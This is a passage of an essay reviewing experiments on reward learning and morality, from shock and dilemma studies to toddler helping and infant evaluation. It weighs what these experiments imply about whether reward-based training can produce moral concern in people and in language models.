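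The researchers fitted Daw's model, which has seven adjustable numbers, and several simpler models to the choices. Some of the simpler models had separate learning rates for shocks and escapes. The best model had five adjustable numbers: those two learning rates, the randomness of choices, a tendency to repeat the last choice, and ω. Allowing ω to differ between self and stranger improved the model further. The average ω was 0.55 when people played for themselves and 0.45 when they played for the stranger, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

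That shift, from slightly more model-based to slightly more model-free, is modest, and "prioritized" in the paper's title is a strong word for it. In the worked example, ignoring the tendency to repeat choices, a person with either weight would switch to B. The advantage of B over A would be 0.055 for someone playing for herself and 0.089 for someone playing for the stranger.

A lower ω could mean more model-free choice or less model-based choice. A statistical analysis that did not rely on the learning models pointed to more model-free choice. The last outcome affected the next choice more when the stranger was at risk, while people used the 70/30 structure about equally for both recipients. Nearly all the difference came from rounds that followed a shock. People were quicker to abandon a choice that had just hurt the stranger than one that had just hurt themselves, even when the shock had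 come by the rare route.

In the worked example, switching to B is a mistake because it raises the stranger's risk of a shock from 47% to 57%. Over the whole experiment, reacting this way did no measurable harm. Simulated learners of the two pure kinds accumulated about the same number of shocks, and participants accumulated about as many when playing for the stranger as when playing for themselves.

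Lockwood and colleagues suggest that people may learn to avoid harming others by a fast and automatic route because harming others has such serious social consequences. They also suggest that it is harder to build a model of someone else's preferences than of one's own. The second explanation doesn't fit this task very well, since participants needed to model which picture led to which zone, and that was no harder to learn on a stranger's behalf. Another possibility is that people made less mental effort for a stranger. Reduced effort should also have shown up after rounds without a shock, and it didn't, but the researchers accept that they have not ruled it out.

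### Brain activity and moral judgments

The scans gave some evidence that the brain processes harm to others partly separately from harm to oneself. In the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, activity followed prediction errors equally for both recipients. In part of the thalamus, a relay structure that also responds to pain, activity rose when the stranger unexpectedly escaped a shock and fell when the participant did. This cluster extended into the neighbouring caudate, but the effect in the caudate alone was not statistically significant. The subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain that earlier studies had linked to helping, was more active when people repeated a choice that had spared the stranger than when they dropped it. It did not show this pattern for choices that had spared the participant.

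Correlations like these can't show that a region is necessary for the learning, and brain damage is better evidence of that. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* compared 28 people who had damage to a nearby frontal region with healthy people and people who had damage elsewhere. Those with the frontal damage were less accurate when learning to win rewards for another person, relative to rounds in which nobody benefited. But the task involved rewards, so the result may not carry over to harm.

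Before the scan, participants answered questions about morality. The more strongly they rejected harming an innocent person to help several others, the more model-free their choices for the stranger were (a correlation of 0.37). Cushman's theory predicts this, since it attributes the rejection of such harm to stored values.

Another result goes against the theory. Participants judged 23 harmful acts that varied separately in how much suffering they caused and how unpleasant they would be to perform. If model-free learning attaches bad feeling to acts, the judgments of the most model-free people should have followed the unpleasantness of the act most closely. Instead, their judgments followed the victim's suffering. Lockwood and colleagues explain that model-free learning responds directly to recent outcomes, which in this task were shocks to a person. That is reasonable, but it also means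 that model-free learning is not as closely tied to caring about acts as the theory suggests. Neither correlation deserves much weight, because the analysis was exploratory and included only 36 people.

### Model-free, or mistaken about the task?

The same pattern of choices might come from people who use a wrong model of the task. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue this in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. They write in their post *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that they had set out to study habits but got results that neither kind of learning could explain, so they concluded that their participants had misunderstood the task. When they rewrote the instructions as a story with physical causes and effects, instead of abstract symbols and numerical probabilities, the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

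The worked example shows how a misunderstanding can look like habit. Suppose a participant picks A, lands in the yellow zone, and wrongly concludes that the routes have swapped, so that A now usually leads to yellow. She does the model-based calculation with the probabilities exchanged and gets a value of 0.432 for A and 0.528 for B. She then switches to B, as a model-free learner would, although she has reasoned about consequences throughout.

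People may also have the right model but not use it. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* used participants' mouse movements to detect what they expected to see next. Many knew which second stage was coming but did not use this knowledge when they made their first choice. The researchers suggest that people may ignore such knowledge when using it doesn't earn them more, and in Lockwood and colleagues' task it earned them nothing.

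Participants in the shock experiment saw abstract pictures and learned the transitions in a practice block instead of from a story. Some of them may well have misunderstood the task, so the weight of 0.45 is poor evidence that people were 55% model-free. The comparison between self and stranger is more reliable, because the same people played under the same rules for both recipients, and a constant misunderstanding would have affected both sets of choices alike.

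Lockwood and colleagues offer a different defence, that their models fitted the two sets of choices equally well. This is less convincing, because a model-free formula can also fit a muddled reasoner's choices well. They also concede that people's particular sensitivity to the stranger's shocks might reflect a slightly more complex model. For example, someone might be more ready to blame the picture she chose, rather than bad luck, when the shock hurt a stranger than when it hurt her. The experiment establishes that people moved away faster from a choice that had hurt somebody else than from one that had hurt themselves, but it leaves open whether they did so without a model.

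### Later attempts to find the difference

Experiments with money have not reproduced the pattern. In *Prosocial learning*, Navidi, Saeedpour and colleagues (2023) had 36 people play for themselves and for a partner who sat beside them and graded their performance. They used a version of the task in which model-based choice earns more. Players relied on model-based choice almost equally for themselves and for their partner. Their model-free choice differed slightly between the two, but the researchers set this difference aside because most players were mainly model-based. The study is not quite a clear failure to replicate, because Lockwood and colleagues found their effect in model-free choice.

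In *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, Huang, Du and Zhen (2026) had 92 participants earn money for themselves and for an anonymous future participant. The weight on model-based values was 0.37 when they chose for themselves and 0.24 when they chose for the other person, while the weight on model-free values did not change. Participants also updated their model-free values more slowly for the other person, who ended up with less money. Huang and colleagues conclude that people put less mental effort into choosing for a stranger. The gap in model-based weight was smaller in participants who cared more about fair shares, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

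Pain may be different from money. In *When Implicit Prosociality Trumps Selfishness* (Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues, 2020), 96 men learned which of two symbols was less likely to bring a painful shock. They chose better when the shocks were for another man than when they were for themselves, because their choices followed the learned values more consistently. The task had only one step, so it can't separate model-free from model-based learning, but the result counts against the idea that people are simply careless when a stranger is at risk of pain. The evidence for the model-free shift comes from 36 people, and nobody seems to have repeated the two-step experiment with shocks in a larger sample.

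### Taking the shocks away

*Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict* (Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2023) comes much closer to the devaluation test. In its online experiment, 79 people chose repeatedly between two symbols. One usually brought the participant more money and gave another person a painful shock. The other usually brought less money and gave a painless shock. Participants saw videos of a face reacting to the shocks. Judging by their choices, 29 clearly favoured sparing the other person, 24 favoured the money, and 26 had no clear preference.

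After ten rounds, a message sometimes told participants that either the shocks or the money would stop. The researchers then looked at the next choice, before anyone had experienced the change. A learner with one stored value for each symbol would choose as before, like the sated rat at the lever, but the participants with clear preferences did not. Those who had been sparing the other person largely lost their preference for the less harmful symbol when the shocks stopped, but kept it when only the money stopped. So they had been avoiding the harmful symbol because of the harm.

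Their choices of the kinder symbol fell to about 50%, however, so they did not all switch to the lucrative one. The model that best predicted this keeps separate expectations for money and shocks, but scales each outcome by how much the person cares about it before learning from it. Let *w* be the weight on money and 1 − *w* the weight on shocks, and count good outcomes as 1 and bad ones as −1. Each symbol brings its usual outcome 80% of the time, so the average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if that outcome is good and −0.6 if it is bad. For someone with a *w* of 0.1, the expected shock values settle near 0.54 for the kinder symbol and −0.54 for the harmful one, and the money values near −0.06 and 0.06. Once the shocks stop, only the small difference in money values is left to guide the choice, which becomes nearly random. People who cared mostly about money showed the reverse pattern, having learned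 comparatively little about which symbol led to shocks.

Fornari and colleagues acknowledge that going through several of these changes may have taught participants to track the two outcomes separately. To reconcile their result with the two-step experiment, they suggest that people may represent the harm a choice leads to but avoid the harder work of tracing a shock back through a rare transition. If so, people could be partly model-free in the two-step task and still respond to the harm itself.

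### The concern came before the learning

In all of these experiments, participants learned which option hurt someone. Nobody fined them for shocking the stranger or praised them for sparing him, so the symbol for his shock could work as a punishment only because they cared about his pain before the experiment began. Lockwood and colleagues' participants rated the stranger's shocks just as unpleasant as their own.

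The same concern appears when there is nothing to learn. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe experiments in which the screen states exactly how much extra money (Δ*m*) and how many extra shocks (Δ*s*) the more harmful option brings. They model its value as

*V*(harm) = (1 − κ)Δ*m* − κΔ*s*

where κ measures aversion to harm. Someone with a κ of 0.6 needs at least 1.5 units of money for each extra shock, and someone with a κ of 0.4 needs only two-thirds of a unit. On average κ was higher for shocks to a stranger than for shocks to oneself, so people demanded more money to hurt somebody else.

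This limits how far the research supports the parity reply, which depends on reward having shaped human moral sensitivity. In these studies, adults used reward learning to apply a concern they already had to pictures they had never seen. The studies don't show that reward produced the concern. They also differ from language-model training, because a symbol on a screen acted as a punishment only through the participants' own concern, whereas a language model's score comes from a separate reward model.

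The question of what served as reward therefore has an unusual answer here, because the learners supplied the reward themselves. The concern behind that reward was also the most important thing participants brought with them. In the two-step experiment, they also brought first-hand experience of how the shocks felt. The two-step results suggest a mixture of kinds of learning, and Fornari and colleagues' results show that the mixture can include an expectation of harm itself.

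Removing the shocks tested whether people were avoiding harm or just avoiding a symbol out of habit, and most of those who had been avoiding harm adjusted their choices. It did not show whether they cared about the victim or wanted to look decent. In Fornari and colleagues' scanner experiment, with an experimenter close by, 13 of 27 people favoured sparing the other person and only 3 favoured the money, a much more lopsided split than online. The researchers suggest that the experimenter's presence may have encouraged good behaviour, although the scanner group also believed that every shock was happening live. Lockwood and colleagues kept the stranger anonymous to reduce concern about appearances, but their participants still knew that researchers were recording every choice.

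## Choosing between moral rules and cost-benefit reasoning after seeing the results

The shock experiments changed which symbol people chose, but they did not test whether anyone's moral views changed. Answering Ayars's objections to Cushman requires evidence that different histories of reward are followed by different moral judgments. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026) provided some in *Learning From Outcomes Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules versus Cost-Benefit Reasoning* (*Nature Human Behaviour*). They gave people a series of moral dilemmas, showed them how each choice turned out, and tested whether their decisions changed.

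### Thirteen dilemmas in a row

Each dilemma set a moral rule against cost-benefit reasoning, which here means comparing how many people each option directly helps or harms. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025) illustrate this conflict in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* with Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables*. When another man is accused of Valjean's old crime, Valjean can confess, as the rule of telling the truth requires, or stay silent and keep helping poor workers as their mayor.

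Across the four experiments, 2,328 participants saw the consequences of each decision before facing the next dilemma. An earlier version of the paper, *Metacognitive Learning from Consequences of Past Choices Shapes Moral Decision-Making* (2024), describes the design with 387 participants. In one condition, choices that followed cost-benefit reasoning consistently turned out well and choices that followed a rule consistently turned out badly. The other condition reversed these outcomes.

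Over just 13 decisions, participants shifted towards whichever strategy was working, both in what they chose and in how morally right they rated the options. They were not aware of the change, which makes it less likely that they were playing along with the experimenters.

The change also carried over to other tasks. The feedback affected participants' answers to the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which they completed after the dilemmas. This questionnaire measures general utilitarian attitudes, including willingness to harm some people in order to benefit others more. Maier and colleagues also found an effect on donation decisions, in which participants had a real incentive to choose what they preferred.

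### Reinforcing a way of deciding

The 13 dilemmas described different situations, so participants could not simply repeat an act that had gone well. In the footbridge case, following the moral rule means doing nothing, but Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026) explain in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* that the dilemmas, some of them drawn from historical events, separate following the rule from doing nothing. A participant who had merely learned to do nothing would therefore have followed the rule in some dilemmas and broken it in others.

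The computational models in the main study indicated that many participants had learned about strategies in general rather than specific acts. The researchers call this metacognitive learning, or learning about one's own ways of thinking. In an everyday example from Tahmasebi and colleagues, a friend asks what you think of her outfit, you tell her honestly that it is out of style, and she looks upset. When your spouse asks about the dinner the next day, you may be less inclined to be honest, even though the words and the listener are different.

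The update rule is the same as before, except that the value belongs to a strategy and the reward, *R*, is 1 if the outcome is good and −1 if it is bad. Suppose both strategies start at 0, the learning rate is 0.3, and a participant uses cost-benefit reasoning in three dilemmas that all end well. Its value rises to 0.657. A standard formula converts the values into a probability of choosing each strategy:

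*P*(cost-benefit) = e^(τ*Q*(cost-benefit)) / (e^(τ*Q*(cost-benefit)) + e^(τ*Q*(rules)))

τ sets how closely choices follow the values. If τ is 2, the probability that she uses cost-benefit reasoning in a fourth, unfamiliar dilemma is 79%, up from 50% at the start.

This learning is as crude as the learning that put the child off hitting, but it strengthens a procedure that responds to the facts of each new case. Someone who has learned to weigh costs and benefits will choose differently when two people are in danger than when two hundred are, even if she has never met either case. A person could therefore pick her strategy in a model-free way and still respond to moral reasons through that strategy. This is the best support for the parity reply in these experiments, because the objection assumes that crude training on reward produces a crude disposition.

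The choice of strategy can still go wrong. In the outfit example, an unpleasant text message the friend had just read may have upset her, so giving up honesty because of her reaction would be a mistake. But outcomes are sometimes good evidence about a strategy. Tahmasebi and colleagues point out that rules can lead to better consequences than calculation when people often mispredict what their actions will do. Someone whose calculations keep ending in disaster has a reason to trust them less. Switching was therefore sensible within the experiment. Changing one's general moral attitudes afterwards is harder to justify, because outcomes that experimenters arranged are poor evidence of how calculation works out elsewhere.

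These results also complicate Cushman's account, in which people condemn harmful acts because of stored feelings about those acts. For one of the experiments, Cheung and colleagues analysed 380 participants' ratings of how they had reached their decisions in two further dilemmas. Participants who said they relied more on rules tended to say they relied less on intuition (a correlation of −0.31). Self-reports are weak evidence about mental processes, but these suggest that following a rule is often different from going with a gut feeling.

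### One dilemma, 125 times

Tahmasebi and colleagues tested whether people attach value to a strategy directly or work out what it is likely to lead to. They adapted the two-step task, whose rare transitions separate these two kinds of learning, and replaced its abstract pictures with a trolley-type dilemma.

The participant works for a railway, and a runaway wagon full of explosives and dangerous pathogens is approaching a junction. On the left track it will run into a city's reservoir. If it explodes there, about 100 people will catch a disease that kills roughly 2% of its victims. The right track is closed for repairs. If the wagon goes that way, it will probably kill the colleague working there, though he might see it and escape. The boss has told employees always to obey closure signs.

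Going left follows the rules against killing, abandoning a colleague and ignoring the sign. Going right is the cost-benefit choice, because it risks one death instead of an expected two deaths and 98 illnesses. Both options require pressing a key, so neither is doing nothing. The computer that controls the junction is faulty and sends the wagon down the wrong track 30% of the time. The participant sees a symbol when this has happened. Either track can lead to a good or bad outcome, and the chances drift over the 125 rounds.

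The table shows how often the 130 participants whose data the researchers analysed repeated their last choice.

| What the computer did | After a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the choice | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| Sent the wagon the other way | 88.6% | 88.7% |

As in the shock task, the two kinds of learner should differ only in the bottom row, where a good outcome should make model-free learners more likely to repeat their choice and model-based learners less likely. Participants responded to the outcome in the top row but not in the bottom row, as expected if the two kinds of learning had opposite effects there that cancelled out. Statistical tests gave evidence of both kinds of learning.

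The computational model gave model-based learning an average weight of 45%, which puts model-free learning only slightly ahead, and the weight was below one half for just 57% of participants. The effects on behaviour were also small, since people repeated their last choice almost nine times in ten whatever had happened. The fitting procedure started by treating every weight between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which pulls the estimate towards the middle for anyone whose choices carry little information. The procedure recovered known weights well in simulations, so people probably do use both kinds of learning, but the exact figure is not very reliable.

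Feher da Silva and Hare objected that participants who are confused by two-step tasks can appear to act out of habit. That objection is weaker here because participants received an explanatory story about a faulty computer, 30 practice rounds and a comprehension test, and still showed some signs of model-free learning.

A more important weakness is that the dilemma never changed, so following the rule always meant sending the wagon left. Participants may have learned about the left track, or even the left-hand key, rather than about following rules. Tahmasebi and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. The evidence for a mixture of learning systems therefore comes from a task that cannot distinguish learning about strategies from learning about acts. Only the 13 varied dilemmas provide evidence that people learn about strategies.

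### The reward was a moral evaluation

The reward in these dilemmas was an outcome such as a colleague escaping or the water staying clean. Participants received no shocks, and no praise for choosing well. Such an outcome can reinforce a choice only if the participant thinks it is good. A participant who didn't care whether the colleague lived would learn nothing, because *R* would be 0 either way and both strategies would keep their starting value of 0.

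*Learning How to Make Moral Decisions*, UC Irvine's outline of a 2026 talk by Lieder, says that participants relied more on whichever strategy had produced morally better consequences "in their view". So their own moral evaluations supplied the signal that reinforced one strategy over the other. The experiments explain how someone who already thinks deaths are bad might come to trust cost-benefit reasoning over rules, but not why she thinks deaths are bad.

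The same was true of the shock experiments, where a symbol worked as a punishment because people cared about the stranger. But an evaluation is easier to revise than a dislike of someone's pain. According to the outline of Lieder's talk, what people learn from an outcome depends on whose welfare they attend to. People who attend to how their choices affected distant strangers learn to give strangers more consideration, while people who attend mainly to their own group become more tribal. Guided reflection on the most important consequences reduces this bias. A person can therefore learn something different from an outcome by thinking about it again.

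An AI system that judged the results of its own answers and learned from those judgments would be closer to the human case than a model scored by human raters. An objector could then ask where the system's standards came from, and a defender of the parity reply would have to answer the same question about people.

### Was the evaluation itself learned from reward?

Adults presumably learned their standards before they entered the laboratory, through decades of praise and blame, much of it for how they treated others. There is some evidence that social feedback can change such standards. *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection* (Calcott and Cushman, 2025) examined how people adjust their moral strategies when they learn what others think. It compared a model in which social influence affects only the current choice with one in which it changes the moral values behind the choice. The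 second model better explained why the changes persisted. Still, people can learn from others' opinions only if they already care about those opinions or trust them as a guide.

That earlier learning also needed a signal. If the signal was another moral evaluation, the same question arises about that one, so the chain has to end in something the child did not learn. If it ends in a built-in moral concern, reward refined human moral sensitivity but did not create it. The parity reply is strongest if the chain ends in something nonmoral, such as physical pain or the pleasure of approval, because moral evaluation would then have grown out of the kind of reward the objector considers inadequate. Blair proposes that children find other people's distress unpleasant from the start. Such a reaction falls between the two, because it is tied to harm but is not yet a judgment about it.

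*A computational theory of learning moral weights* (Spiteri, Maier and Lieder, 2026) outlines how concern for others might grow out of ordinary gains and losses. A moral weight is the importance a person gives to someone else's welfare relative to their own. In the model, an agent who takes a stranger's welfare into account increases the weight it gives to strangers if the outcome is better than expected and reduces it if the outcome is worse. According to the theory, markets keep producing small pleasant surprises of the kind that increase this weight. *How Markets Teach Us to Care about Strangers* (Spiteri, 2026) gives the opposite example of someone who pays for a used bicycle online, never receives it, and then cares a little less about strangers.

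The researchers simulated agents in markets that reward cooperation with strangers and in environments that reward exploiting them. The simulations reproduced two patterns in real data. In small-scale societies, people who depend more on market exchange give more money to anonymous strangers in experiments. In Italy, a researcher dropped nearly 1,000 stamped letters across 188 towns, and people posted more of them in towns with higher employment rates.

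A simulation can show that a mechanism can produce a pattern, but other mechanisms might produce it too. Towns with more employment differ from other towns in many other ways. The experiments by Peysakhovich and Rand that Spiteri describes are better evidence of cause and effect. Participants spent time in a setting where cooperating benefited them or in one where it didn't, and those from the first setting were afterwards more generous to new people. But they may have learned what to expect of others, or what counts as normal behaviour, without coming to care more about anyone.

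Even if the theory is right, its support for the parity reply is awkward. A stranger's suffering matters just as much after a bicycle fraud as before it, so if people's concern rises and falls with how well strangers have treated them, it is following a correlate of reward rather than how much the suffering matters.

To show that reward can produce a moral evaluation, researchers would need learners who start out indifferent to some outcome, and a reward that doesn't depend on anyone's moral concern for it. After the reward stopped, the learners would have to keep treating the outcome as bad, even when this left them worse off. They would also have to condemn other people for causing it, because, as Ayars's café example shows, a lasting aversion can exist without any thought of wrongdoing. Finally, the outcome itself should now work as a punishment from which they learn new choices, as the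 colleague's death did in the wagon task. Adults are unsuitable for most of this because they already have views about nearly everything that matters morally. Researchers could instead follow children from infancy and record how adults respond to them before the evaluations appear.

### The four questions, and a rule about dice

In the studies by Maier, Tahmasebi and their colleagues, the reward was an imagined outcome, and it was rewarding because of the participants' own standards. The learning was a mixture of the two kinds. Participants already knew how to use both moral rules and cost-benefit reasoning, so feedback only had to change how much they used each one.

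These studies can't show what people do when the rewarded choice differs from the one moral reasons support, because the reward was the participants' own view of what was morally better. *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (Kusev, Martin and colleagues, 2025) used a signal with no moral content. In its scenario, kidnappers hold two groups of strangers and will kill whichever group the participant does not save. Each group appears as a picture of a die, with the people drawn inside its spots. During training the groups were equally large, so twelve people might appear as two spots of six or four spots of three. For some participants the computer marked the die with more spots as correct, and for others the die with fewer. A control group got no feedback.

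People learned these arbitrary rules within 30 rounds. In an experiment with 130 participants, they kept following the rules after the feedback stopped. In a second experiment, with 240 participants, one of the groups was larger in each of the 20 test rounds. The table shows how often people saved the larger group.

| Feedback in training | Larger group had more spots | Larger group had fewer spots |
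|---|---|---|
| More spots is correct | 97% | 66% |
| Fewer spots is correct | 67% | 96% |
| None | 85% | 89% |

When the trained rule favoured the smaller group, people still saved the larger one about two-thirds of the time, but they would have done so far more often without training. In about a third of their choices, 30 rounds of feedback led them to save the smaller group because of the number of spots on a die, which cannot morally justify letting more people die.

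In these conditions, the more consistently people had followed the rule in training, the less likely they were to save the larger group later (correlations of −0.71 and −0.63). Kusev and colleagues emphasise the flexibility of those who abandoned the rule and interpret these correlations as further evidence of switching, but the correlations are evidence against it.

Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles training a model on raters' marks, and it left people partly attached to something that correlated with reward. Most of their choices moved back towards saving more lives because of a concern they had before the training started. The hostages were imaginary, though, and some participants may have assumed they were still supposed to find the answer the computer would mark as correct.

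## Young children who help without reward and refuse unfair orders

Adults like those in the dice experiment already care about saving lives. To find out whether reward creates such a concern, researchers have to study very young children, who are only beginning to show it.

### Fetching a stranger's pen

Children begin to help adults with practical problems soon after their first birthday. The psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello first showed this by putting 18-month-olds in ten situations in which an adult was struggling to do something. The children were more likely to fetch an object that the adult had dropped by accident than one he had thrown down on purpose, so they weren't fetching things just for fun.

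Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, then tested how rewards affect this helping. An experimenter at a desk dropped a pen or a ball of paper and strained to reach it. For 15 seconds she looked only at the object. If the child still hadn't brought it, she named it and looked back and forth between it and the child.

In the first phase, 36 children each helped the experimenter five times. She gave 12 of them a toy cube each time, saying "For this, you get a cube", and the cubes jingled when the children dropped them into a machine. She thanked and praised another 12. With the remaining 12, she took the object and carried on without a word. In the second phase, no child got anything for helping, and a musical toy stood in the opposite corner, so most children had to stop playing to help.

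| What helping brought in the first phase | How often children helped in the second phase |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% |
| Praise | 81% |
| A cube | 53% |

The children who had been given a material reward helped significantly less than either of the other groups. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect, and had already seen it in older children, who drew less after drawing for a prize. Rewards also seem to weaken kindness that requires giving something up. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, found that among 96 three-year-olds, those who had earlier been rewarded for sharing equally were less willing to give up something of their own to even out an unfair split.

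The 2008 experiment was small, and it excluded 18 children who did not help five times in the first phase, 13 of whom never helped at all. Its results therefore describe toddlers who were already willing to help. Rewards reduced helping, but only two of the rewarded children stopped completely. In *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), a replication with four-year-olds, no rewarded child stopped helping.

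The simplest models of reward learning don't predict this drop. Suppose a child gets satisfaction worth 0.5 from helping, a cube adds 1, and the learning rate is 0.3. If helping starts with a value of 0.5, five rewarded acts raise it to 1.5 − 0.7⁵ = 1.33. When the cubes stop, the value falls back towards 0.5 but never below it, so the rewarded children should have helped at least as much as the unrewarded ones. A model-based learner who noticed that the cubes had stopped would value helping at 0.5, the same as an unrewarded child. To explain the drop, a theorist has to add an assumption, such as that a missing cube feels like a loss. Warneken and Tomasello suggest instead that rewards turn an activity children enjoyed for itself into a means of getting something else.

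Toddlers also don't seem to need an audience, whose approval would be a less obvious reward than a cube. In *Parental Presence and Encouragement Do Not Influence Helping in Young Children* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2013), 24-month-olds could fetch an object for an unfamiliar adult, and neither a parent's presence nor encouragement changed how much they helped. In *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016), children of 25 and 28 months fixed a problem for an adult who was facing away and didn't know she needed help. Unlike toddlers, preschoolers and adults help differently depending on who is watching.

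### Wrong even if the teacher allows it

A child can enjoy helping without thinking that anyone ought to help. Elliot Turiel, Judith Smetana and other psychologists study children's judgments of right and wrong by telling them short stories about misbehaviour and varying what the authorities permit. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* summarises more than 100 such studies. Three-year-olds say that hitting is wrong both at home and at school, even if teachers or parents allow it and no rule forbids it. They explain that it hurts or is unfair. But they think it is fine to call a teacher by her first name if she agrees. Researchers call hitting a moral transgression and using a teacher's first name a conventional one. They have since asked criminal offenders the same questions.

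In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton cites evidence that children also act on such judgments. He reports that three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures resist an authority's rules when they consider them unduly harmful or unfair, and give the harm or unfairness as their reason. They will also share their winnings with a partner whom an authority has treated unfairly.

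Like the parents who stop punishing in the earlier example, a teacher who permits hitting removes the punishment but not the other child's pain. A child who thought hitting was bad only because it led to trouble should accept the permission. A child who relied on a stored value should reject it, but should also reject permission to break a convention that adults had often enforced. Children usually change their verdict on the convention when the reason for it disappears, and keep their verdict on hitting because the reason for it is still there. This pattern fits neither kind of learner, but reasons-responsiveness requires it.

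A recent experiment makes that finding look less secure. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) showed 62 American four-year-olds videos of harms such as hitting and hair-pulling, of conventional offences such as wearing pajamas to school, and of one child taking more than another. The children rated harm as clearly worse than the other two. The researchers then asked 30 of them whether each act they had called bad would be okay if their teacher said so. For each kind of act, the children answered "not okay" 64% to 70% of the time. They refused permission for pajamas about as often as for hitting, as a learner with stored values would. The sample is too small to justify setting aside the earlier studies, but the severity ratings are now better evidence for the distinction than the question about authority.

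The children also rated unequal shares about as bad as breaking a convention, even when the videos stressed that the two children in them had worked equally hard. In earlier experiments that Yucel and colleagues describe, children judged unfairness more severely once someone pointed out the harm it did. Young children's moral judgments may therefore depend on whether they can see somebody getting hurt, which they often can't when something is unfair.

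### Rewards the experimenters did not control

A reinforcement theorist can accept these results and still say that reward produced them. The experimenters withheld cubes, praise and permission, but the children may have been getting reward from another source.

One candidate is relief. Watching an adult strain for a pen is mildly unpleasant, and handing her the pen ends that. This would explain why children help without praise, and even help someone who hasn't noticed her problem. It would also explain why hitting seems worse to them than wearing pajamas, since only hitting makes someone cry. Ball, Smetana and Sturge-Apple (2016), in *Following My Head and My Heart*, tested 108 children aged about three and a half and found that the more empathic ones judged moral transgressions more severely, but not conventional ones. But relief, like the stranger's shocks in the two-step experiment, works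 as a signal only for someone who already cares about the other person.

Approval doesn't have this problem, because a baby could like smiles without caring about anyone's welfare. If parents beam whenever a baby hands them something, the act acquires a stored value, and the child may go on helping when nobody smiles. How long that could last depends on the learning rate. The unrewarded children in the 2008 experiment helped about 13 times in a row without thanks. At a learning rate of 0.3, a value that came entirely from approval would have fallen to 1% of its original size by then, and the children should have left to play with the musical toy. At a rate of 0.05, about half of it would remain. So approval can explain the result only if toddlers unlearn slowly, or if they don't take a stranger's silence as a sign of how other adults will react. Warneken and Tomasello add that 14-month-olds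 have had very few opportunities to be rewarded for helping, although they did not record what happened in the children's homes.

Cushman's theory also allows for learning from punishments that children only see or hear about. Children who explain a rule by saying "because it hurts" might simply be repeating what adults say when they stop a fight. But adults warn children about conventions too, so the theorist has to assume that adults point to the victim when they warn about harm and to the rule when they warn about conventions. Adults probably do this, but a child who takes in that difference has learned a reason along with the punishment.

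Following children from infancy could help distinguish these explanations from a built-in concern. If helping appears at about the same age in families that praise it and families that ignore it, approval can't be its source. A correlation between praise and early helping would be harder to interpret, because parents who praise kindness may also pass on genes for a kind temperament. It would be better to randomly assign some parents to praise helping more often and others to praise something unrelated, such as stacking blocks.

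An experiment could also have adults consistently scold children for breaking an invented convention, such as putting a hat on the wrong peg, but overlook an invented way of causing pain. If the children later refused permission for the painful act but not for the hat, the scolding could not explain the difference. The result would not show whether their concern about pain was innate or learned earlier.

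### Do infants prefer helpers?

Evidence of moral evaluation in babies would settle the matter more quickly, since babies have had little time to learn. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants a character trying and failing to climb a hill. A second character helped it up and a third pushed it down. When the infants could choose between the last two, they preferred the helper. Many people took this as a sign that humans begin life with some capacity to tell good behaviour from bad.

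The ManyBabies project, in which laboratories around the world repeat influential infant studies, reported its test of this finding in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months and analyzed data from 567. When the characters helped or hindered a climber, 49.3% of infants chose the helper, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed an inanimate object instead, and 55.9% of infants chose the character that pushed it up, which was also not significantly different from chance.

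This sample is far larger than the original, so the hill experiment, the best-known evidence for innate moral evaluation, can no longer be cited as established. The result doesn't show that infants lack the capacity, since they may not have understood the scene, or the preference may develop later. It also doesn't bear directly on toddlers' helping, because wanting to help someone is a different ability from judging how a third party behaved. But on this evidence, moral evaluation begins late enough for a good deal of learning to have come first.

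### Treats as messages

So far reward has been a quantity that a learner gets more or less of, but parents who give a child candy for using the toilet may intend something different. The child could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be the right thing to do, since his parents rewarded it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested which of these lessons people mean to teach.

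In one experiment, adults trained a cartoon dog on a grid of nine squares. The dog had to follow a path from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right (up, up, right, right) and stay out of the garden that filled the other four squares. If a trainer gives 1 point for every correct step and takes away 1 for every wrong one, the dog can earn points by walking in a loop. It goes up, up and right, then down through two garden squares and left to where it started. Four of those steps are correct, counting the one that takes it out of the garden, and two are wrong, so the loop earns 4 − 2 = 2 points. If a day lasts ten steps, a dog that goes straight home earns 4 points, and a dog that walks the loop before going home earns 6.

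A dog that maximises its points therefore takes the detour, while one that takes the points to mean "right" and "wrong" goes home. Trainers would avoid creating such loops if they thought of rewards as incentives, but would see no harm in them if they thought of rewards as messages.

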